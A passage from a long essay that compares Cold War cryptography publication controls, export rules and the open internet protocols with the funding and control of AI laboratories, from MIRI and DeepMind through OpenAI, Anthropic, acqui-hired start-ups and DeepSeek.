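Inman first sought a law, and his staff drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive work on codes for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress and the Carter administration wanted looser military control over trade and research, and the bill did not become law. Inman then visited Berkeley, where the faculty argued with him for an hour. The mood changed when the vice-chancellor asked them how they would deal with the danger if Inman was telling the truth about it.

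These talks led in 1980 to a study group under the American Council on Education, an association of universities. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it proposed a trial in which authors could send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would promptly explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Hellman voted for the plan after private conversations with Inman. Davida cast the only vote against it. He thought nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory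 one.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through. The NSA judged two of them sensitive, and Wallerstein writes that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcomes. In 1989 the NSA put its approval rate at about 93%, so the share it objected to may have grown. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had asked for few changes, with no apparent lasting effect on academic work. This is decent evidence that the scheme rarely blocked papers, but weaker evidence about what researchers chose to study, because the figures leave out papers they never submitted and projects they never began.

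The scheme also suited a very small field. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as anyone, and problem papers were rare, but the agency still worried that a breakthrough would get past it while a journal was already considering the paper. AI is a far larger field. Hao and colleagues' count of foundation-model papers comes to more than 2,000 a year. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied, although the National Research Council described it as still running in 1996.

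### The paper that Xerox held back

A company with government customers could be easier to influence than a professor. Merkle, one of the students on the Cornell stage, later joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he wrote a paper on encryption methods for ordinary computers. Until then, encryption had either used special hardware or run slowly. His methods could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a workstation. In July 1989 he learned that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal.

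John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant in San Francisco, had a copy of Merkle's paper. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox if the paper came out. He added, "Happily, however, I do not sell anything to the NSA," and posted the whole text on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. He also offered printed copies for $10 each, because the export rules exempted anything the public could freely buy.

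Xerox's reasons for its decision are uncertain. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that the company denied that NSA pressure influenced it, although its officials also insisted that the agency had asked it not to publish. The agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Merkle wrote to the more than 8,000 sites that had received the paper to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore faced no charges and Xerox did not sue. He had far fewer resources than Xerox, but he did not depend on the NSA for anything it could withhold.

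### From papers to products

By then the government had found that products were easier to control than papers. *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (Diffie and Landau, 2002) describes how it controlled them through export licences. Encryption counted as a munition, so the State Department, advised by the NSA, had to approve each foreign sale. No law limited encryption inside the United States, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a separate, stronger version for American customers was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many firms therefore sold weak encryption, or none, in the United States too.

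A shorter key made a code weaker because an attacker could try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The NSA had already influenced key lengths in the 1970s, when the government adopted a standard code based on an IBM design. IBM wanted 64 bits and the agency wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman campaigned for a longer key and lost. The agency's other changes seem to have strengthened the code against an attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

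In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quicker export approval for products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try all of those keys in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer roughly 5,500 years. Netscape released its web browser in a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. The stronger edition was so hard to get that most Americans also ended up with the weaker one.

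The White House proposed a compromise in April 1993. A chip called Clipper would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA method, and government agencies would keep copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Nearly every written comment the government received opposed the plan, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in a telephone device, but few people wanted the device.

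### The Bernstein case

Export rules still posed a legal risk to individuals who published software. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, spent several years under criminal investigation before the government dropped the matter. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked for permission before publishing. He had noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. His program Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, turned such a function into an encryption method, which showed that the distinction made little sense. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence for the program, for instructions in English and even for his academic paper.

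Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June the State Department conceded that the paper needed no licence, but the case over the program continued. The district court held the regulations unconstitutional in 1996. The government then moved them to the Commerce Department, and the court held them unconstitutional again in 1997.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which American courts allow only under strict conditions. The export rules met none of the conditions the court considered. Officials could refuse a licence for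 whatever they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they had referred a case to the president, and no court could review the result. The government argued that code differed from other writing because it could control a machine, but the majority held that a practical use did not cancel the protection. It expressed no opinion on object code, the form that computers run and people do not normally read.

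The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government changed the regulations before the rehearing. Back in the district court, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reports that the judge relied on those assurances and dismissed the case without ruling on the current regulations. Bernstein had won the freedom to continue his work, but his case set no lasting precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought a similar case in Ohio, points out in a comment on LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his own appeal became the leading authority that programs are protected speech.

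### Why the export rules failed

From 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed American companies to sell encryption with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses, and ordinary retail encryption products to foreign governments. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online, provided they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. Companies still needed a licence to sell specialised products to foreign governments, and the bureau kept its restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

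Diffie and Landau say that export control prevented the wide use of cryptography for forty years and then failed within ten. In 1950 the policy cost American companies almost nothing, since few foreigners wanted to buy encryption. The United States accounted for about half the world's economy, and later its companies dominated the computer market, so restricting them affected most customers. The companies were also easy to find and punish.

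During the 1990s those conditions changed. Internet commerce needed encryption, and computer makers in Europe and Asia could supply it if Americans could not. Open-source programs had no single manufacturer to license, and if an operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers elsewhere could add it. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could afford to build strong encryption into it. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded other countries to agree to some controls, but European governments lost interest when they learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that they suspected of commercial spying.

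Diffie and Landau had a stake in the issue. Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, which sold computers abroad. But the timing supports their emphasis on commerce. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it, and the White House announced its own change before the full House voted. The Bernstein decision had come only four months before the announcement, so fear of losing in the Supreme Court may also have contributed.

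The researchers won the freedom to publish about two decades before most people used their inventions. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that less foreign traffic became encrypted than he had feared, because for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. The NSA also kept some influence in less visible ways, by continuing to fund research and advise on official standards. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that it had placed a secret weakness in one of those standards.

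### The internet protocols

The demand that defeated the export rules came from the internet, another product of publicly funded research. Its basic protocols are rules for splitting data into packets, addressing them and checking that they arrive. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the original design in 1974. The US Defense Department paid for the work, and its research network, the ARPANET, switched to the protocols at the start of 1983. The department also paid programmers at Berkeley to build them into a version of the Unix operating system, which spread through universities. Anyone could read the specifications for free. The NSF later ran a national network for universities on the same protocols, and left long-distance traffic to commercial carriers in 1995.

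The NSA is part of the same Defense Department, so the department was paying some researchers to spread protocols while trying to stop others from spreading encryption. The NSA objected because it learned less when more people used good encryption. The research agency supported shared protocols because it wanted machines from many makers to exchange data, and a protocol becomes more useful with every computer that adopts it. The network researchers published freely despite having a military sponsor, but their freedom was never tested as Hellman's was.

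Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) presents this history as a model for AI. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that telephone and computer companies had every reason to make the internet a closed system. In his account, it stayed open because individuals such as Cerf and the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, made particular decisions at critical moments. He wants AI researchers to do the same by building a well-funded research commons.

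Konwinski is right that the outcome was not inevitable. Governments and many large companies backed OSI, a rival set of protocols, and from 1990 the US government told its agencies to buy equipment that supported it. The research protocols won largely because they already worked and came free with Unix. In 1993 CERN, the physics laboratory where Berners-Lee worked, gave up its rights to the basic web software. Gopher, a competing system from the University of Minnesota, lost support after the university announced fees for some users. The history of Minitel in France also favours his view. The French telephone administration ran this popular online service from the early 1980s and decided which services could join, and the open web eventually displaced it.

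But Konwinski says little about the state. Those people could make their decisions because taxpayers covered the costs, and nobody needed to recover an investment by charging for the protocols. American regulators had also forced the telephone monopoly to let customers attach other firms' equipment to its lines. The telephone companies of the 1970s are also a poor comparison for today's AI developers, because AT&T had shown little interest in the ARPANET, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already make the most capable models. A research group could write a competing protocol for the price of a few salaries, while Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

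Open protocols also did not prevent a few companies from gaining power elsewhere. Google and Amazon built their businesses on these protocols and now run some of the largest cloud computing services. Konwinski counts cloud computing among the benefits of an open internet, but it is also one of the main reasons small AI groups depend on a few suppliers. The internet is therefore a good precedent for keeping shared tools, data formats and published methods open, but it gives much less reason to expect that independent groups can build frontier models.

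### What the four cases have in common with AI

| | Cost of the decisive work | Ease of copying | Civilian demand | Legal protection | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketry | 300 million marks for Peenemünde | Low: needs factories and test sites | Almost none | Weak in Germany after 1933 | Enthusiasts and donors, then the German army |
| Fission | $6,000 for early materials at Columbia, $2 billion for the bomb | High for ideas, very low for materials | Electric power, but years away | Weak: the 1946 law covered even private ideas | Universities, then the US government |
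| Cryptography | Salaries, small grants and ordinary computers | Very high | Small in the 1970s, large by the late 1990s | Strong for papers, disputed for software | Universities, companies, the NSF and the Navy |
| Internet protocols | Salaries and a publicly funded network | Very high | Small at first, then enormous | Hardly needed, since the sponsor wanted publication | The Defense Department and the NSF |

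AI research meets these conditions unevenly. A theorem, a small experiment or a study of an open-weight model resembles cryptography research, because it costs little and anyone can copy the result. Training a frontier model is closer to the Manhattan Project in cost, although private companies pay for most of it. Once a developer releases a model's weights, they are as easy to copy as a program, but a group that has them still needs the chips to train the next model.

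Civilian demand for AI is already strong, which makes a general ban costly for any government. But in cryptography, that demand helped researchers mainly because companies wanted freedom to sell the technology, just as researchers wanted freedom to publish their work. A leading AI developer may instead prefer rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Legal protection for model weights is also uncertain. American law protects papers well, and probably source code too, but people don't read weights the way they read either of those. A court might therefore treat weights more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion.

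Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are famous examples chosen with their outcomes already known. Their conditions also vary together: the two fields that states took over were expensive and had military uses in wartime, while the two that stayed open were cheap and developed in a country at peace with strong free-speech law. The table can't show which of those differences mattered most.

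Changes within a single case are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same. Rockets were no cheaper in 1934 than in 1932, but the German army could close private rocket groups once Hitler had removed the constitutional limits on the army's power. This suggests law matters even when the work is still small. American encryption was as easy to copy in 1980 as in 1999, yet the government gave up its export rules only after businesses needed strong encryption and foreign competitors could sell it. Neither comparison isolates a single cause, since the German army was also rearming and the Cold War had ended.

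## Small laboratories that set out to build general AI, 2000 to 2026

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit funded by donations that later became MIRI. It aimed to build general AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, the institute was still asking on its website in 2006 for money to create an AI that would improve itself. Nobody then knew what general AI would cost. If the hard part was a handful of ideas, as it had been in public-key cryptography, a few good mathematicians had as much chance as a corporation and would not need a powerful sponsor.

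### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. There Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for what he expected. A team much like the AI teams of the day would combine published research with a few deep insights of its own. It would work in private until it had a program good enough at programming to improve itself. The improved version would be even better at improving itself, and the program would soon be far more capable than anything else in the world. Both men called this sudden rise "foom".

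Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction, with improvements in place of neutrons. If each improvement makes k further improvements possible and k is 0.9, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. But growth can be very fast if k is even slightly above 1. In his example, plutonium with a k of 1.0006 can double its output of neutrons in a tenth of a second, because the roughly 1,155 rounds needed are each extremely short. He thought a program's rounds would be short too, since an ordinary processor core runs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week. His argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week, provided the gains stayed inside one project.

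A small group could win this way only if few ideas were missing, hardware was cheap and rivals could not catch up in time. Yudkowsky believed all three conditions held. He guessed in 2011 that about ten more major insights would be enough. He had earlier estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human intelligence. He also pointed out that the AI projects he knew of had designs too different for one to use another's improvements. Hanson objected that if the rise took two years, the world might notice after one and have a year to destroy the project. Yudkowsky replied that keeping something secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

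Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team was years ahead of everyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the example missed the point, because Engelbart's tools only slightly improved the team's ability to make new ones, whereas an AI would be rewriting the system that did its thinking.

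They also disagreed about where intelligence comes from. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design of a mind, while Hanson emphasised the knowledge and routines it has built up. Hanson asked his audience to imagine a city in the desert with a better street plan than New York's. Few people would move there, because New York's advantage lies in everything that already goes on in it. He argued that a machine in a basement would likewise start far behind a world of people who trade their discoveries. He also expected AI designs to converge, as new technologies usually do, which would make improvements easier to share. He still gave the basement scenario a small chance and was glad that someone was working on it.

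### Bostrom and Christiano on the size of the winning project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the size of a project to build superintelligence would depend on the method. Copying a human brain into a computer would require a large project, because it would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. He was less sure about AI, which might need a very large research programme or only a small group, and he wrote that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either". According to Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a small project is most plausible if the necessary insights have accumulated in published work and someone only has to put them together. Bostrom thought governments that foresaw this might monitor or take over the leading projects, though they could easily miss a small one kept secret from the start.

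He also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A handful of people can control a company that employs thousands. Control mattered more than headcount for the laboratories that followed, because they grew quickly and their founders' promises were mostly about who would be in charge.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who replied in Grace's discussion, gave an economic reason to doubt that a small group could win. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would be equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. A thousandfold jump would make it equivalent to $1 trillion, less than the world spent on its armed forces. With anything smaller, larger groups would overtake it. Christiano expected the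 team to sell its technology to pay for growth, but then others would have the technology too. One commenter objected that a project could seize resources instead of producing them. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate the assets of a firm that dominant.

### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about hardware. The current era of AI dates from 2012, when three researchers in Toronto trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger than they otherwise could have. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the compute used in training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, growing by a factor of about 65,000.

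He was also wrong about sharing, which has turned out close to what Hanson expected. Most AI systems now use neural networks, very often the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. An improvement to the transformer helps with speech, images and text. Programmers can even combine two models by averaging their weights, if both started from the same weights.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about content. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But Hanson had put his hopes in Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand, and expected machines to use it before they could learn from ordinary writing. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying human games, which Yudkowsky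 took as support for his side. But according to the 2023 essay, later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human examples to get started. That is true of StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself.

The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but its readers disagreed about the scoring because many of the predictions were vague. It predates much of the relevant evidence. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so the feedback Yudkowsky described may still turn out to be strong. If so, it will probably start in a company with enormous data centres.

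Some people still defend the "basement scenario", in which a small group builds general AI with modest resources. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) argues that an undiscovered learning method closer to the brain's could need far less compute than today's models. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so this is at least physically possible. A small group betting on such a method can stay autonomous with little money, but it will have little influence until the method works.

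### DeepMind and Google

The investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, also backed DeepMind, a small company with a similar aim that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. By the same account, Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, and early investors made a 5,000% return. The news site Sifted puts the price at $400 million. Hassabis saw the sale as a way to get money and computers without spending his time on fundraising.

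The founders asked for safeguards as part of the deal, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of general AI by bringing the best developers into a single team, and in 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans and then helped to start a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt double-crossed, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, which is quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. In 2008 Hanson had listed leaks among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead, and DeepMind's plans leaked through its own safety meeting.

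In late 2015 DeepMind's founders began negotiating for more independence. They wanted a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three independents. They also prepared to leave Google, with a plan to raise $5 billion elsewhere and a promise of $1 billion from Hoffman. In mid-2017, at a gathering in the Scottish Highlands, Suleyman told the whole staff that DeepMind would become a separate organisation. Weeks later Google returned the proposal covered in corrections.

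Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's managers had suggested a partial spin-off and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They got neither, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's accounts help explain why its managers had so little leverage. In 2019 the company lost £477 million, and Alphabet's companies wrote off £1.1 billion that it owed them. The $5 billion plan would have covered losses at that rate for about eight years, but only if costs stopped rising. Google also owned the code and patents, so if the founders had left, they could have taken only the people who chose to follow them.

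DeepMind still did research that its founders cared about. Sifted says it operated largely independently for years, with Google's hardware and the freedom to pursue long-term questions. Its AlphaFold program, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But this independence lasted only as long as Google wanted it to. In April 2023, under pressure from other companies' chatbots, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory, Google Brain. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote.

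In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair. Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, reports that his successor answers directly to Google's chief executive, and that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously during a difficult year, so their fears are weak evidence of what will happen. Still, twelve years after the sale, DeepMind's autonomy depends on Google keeping its promise.

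### OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They said it would not need to make a financial return and would share its work widely. Donors pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million. By 2017 the founders had concluded that building general AI would cost billions of dollars a year. Musk wanted control of a new for-profit company, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

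Even the full $1 billion would not have lasted long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion, spends it only on training one leading model a year, and pays $10 million for the first. The next four cost $24 million, $58 million, $138 million and $332 million, which brings the total to $562 million. The sixth costs almost $800 million, but the laboratory has only $438 million left. It has to fall behind or find an investor, and an investor who provides that much will want something in return. If the laboratory takes the money and trains a better model, its rivals need more money to match it.

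In March 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained a share of the profits and a licence to use the models in its own products. It had no board seat, and its licence did not cover general AI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved general AI.

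On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

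Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) traces the dispute that led to Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to disagreements over safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Whatever the cause, the directors could legally remove Altman but could not keep the company running without its staff. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the models, so the staff could credibly threaten to resume their work there.

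Investors then began to push for a new structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but could sharply reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not converted by the end of the year. Former employees, Musk and many charities opposed the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, questioned the company about it. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

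The final arrangement, made in October 2025, removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's rights to the technology now run until 2032 and include models developed after general AI. If OpenAI announces that it has achieved general AI, an independent panel must confirm the claim. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about 19 times what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by 2023. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

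OpenAI's board lost its independence within a week in 2023, but OpenAI's status as a charity was harder to remove. The nonprofit kept its formal control partly because the attorneys general, who neither worked for OpenAI nor held shares in it, could have gone to court to defend that control.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in early 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. They raised $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022, most of the second sum from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people close to it. FTX went bankrupt a few months later, but its shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so the bankruptcy did not give anyone else a say in how Anthropic was run.

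Anthropic designed its safeguard with commercial pressure in mind. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of the directors and eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly and limits how far the trustees can defy united investors.

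Anthropic's largest early investors were big cloud companies. Amazon committed $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and became Anthropic's main cloud and training partner. Google had invested about $3 billion by early 2025 and owned 14%, without voting rights or a board seat. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion more, and as part of the deal Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Axios reported at the time that Anthropic expected to reach an annual revenue rate of $9 billion by the end of the year.

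Anthropic has avoided depending on one supplier of computing power, whereas OpenAI did so for years. If Amazon made an unacceptable demand, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google or Microsoft. It still needs at least one of them, and its need for money has changed some of its policies. In 2024 it ruled out taking money from Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff, in a memo that later leaked, that the company would seek investment from Gulf states because it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it. He acknowledged that this could enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the next funding round.

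In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. One of its founders said it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors moved ahead. That argument would justify dropping almost any burdensome commitment that rivals don't share, though many people at Anthropic may sincerely believe that it is better for a careful company to be at the frontier than behind it.

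The company also prepared to sell shares to the public, and in November 2026 it filed an amended S-1, the document American regulators require before such a sale. A listing would spread ownership among many investors and reduce the company's reliance on any one of them. It would also require the company to report results every quarter and let shareholders sue over misleading statements. The trust has not yet faced a public conflict like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows how well it would withstand one.

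### Start-ups whose staff left for large companies

Other well-funded companies stopped competing to build general AI within a few years. In 2024 three of them made deals in which a large company hired their leaders and many of their staff and paid to license their technology.

| Start-up | Money raised | Large company and date | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff |
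| Adept | $414 million | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive and about two-thirds of staff |
| Character.AI | About $190 million | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |

The start-up survives such a deal, usually with a more modest business. Its investors get money from the licence fee, and the large company gets the people without formally buying the start-up, so competition authorities are less likely to review the deal beforehand. Britain's regulator did examine Microsoft's hiring from Inflection and decided that it counted as a merger under British law, but cleared it in September 2024.

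These deals ended the laboratories' independence, just as an acquisition would have. The clearest case is Inflection, whose chief executive, Suleyman, had tried to separate DeepMind from Google. He started Inflection in 2022 with wealthy backers, including Microsoft, and raised more than ten times what OpenAI had received in donations. Two years later he was running Microsoft's consumer AI division.

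Senior researchers gained considerable bargaining power. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to co-found Character.AI and returned in the 2024 deal, helped lead work on Google's Gemini models. Nolan reports that Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026, the same week that Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that rivals were recruiting aggressively and that some people wanted shares in companies about to go public. Someone in Shazeer's position can refuse an employer's demands by leaving, but has few other employers to choose from if they want to keep training frontier models.

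### What cloud companies get for their money

The US Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In a January 2025 report, the commission's staff put the investments at more than $20 billion in total. They found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue, and varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Some partners also had access to the developers' models, technical information and confidential business data.

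An investment of this kind costs the cloud company less than it appears to, because much of the money comes back as sales. The developer gets chips it might not otherwise obtain, but it also builds its software around one supplier's machines, which makes leaving expensive. The report warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing and skilled engineers. It did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and the companies have since changed the contracts it described. Its evidence is still unusually good, because the staff read the agreements themselves instead of relying on press releases.

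### New laboratories with famous founders

Researchers who disliked the large companies' choices kept starting companies of their own. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised more than $1 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun, who had clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction of research, left to work on models that reason about the physical world. Axios notes that many of these founders chose subjects they thought the large companies were neglecting.

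A famous founder can raise a billion dollars before having a product, which gives the laboratory a few years of autonomy. Safe Superintelligence also said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so customers can't divert it from that goal. But large companies can still approach its people. In 2025 Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy the company, and Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. Two of Murati's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Some investors also come from within the industry. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD were among the investors when the personal-AI company River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, according to the list of deals in Nolan's newsletter.

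In November 2025 Axios put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said it would soon approach $1 billion. A budget of $1 billion would then cover one model and leave nothing for salaries or failed attempts. Axios also suggested that large companies might eventually buy promising start-ups that ran short of money.

Very few companies raise enough money to pay for several frontier models. The data firm Crunchbase counted $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, of which $242 billion went to AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo together raised $188 billion, or 78% of the AI total. Several enormous deals made investment more concentrated that quarter than usual. The other AI companies still shared $54 billion, which is a lot of money for work that does not require a frontier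 model.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer already used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released its V3 model in December 2024. Liang had said in interviews that venture capitalists wanted a quick return, which a research laboratory could not promise, and that the company's main difficulty was getting advanced chips, not money.

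V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, and DeepSeek reported that its training had cost $5.6 million. The company calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, though many readers took it as the price of building such a model. At November 2026 prices for H100s, the same hours would cost about $8.2 million.

The chip-hours are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule for training compute applies to the smaller number:

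6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the main training run takes about 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million for that run and the rest for later stages. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier. DeepSeek's engineers had saved a great deal of computing through good design.

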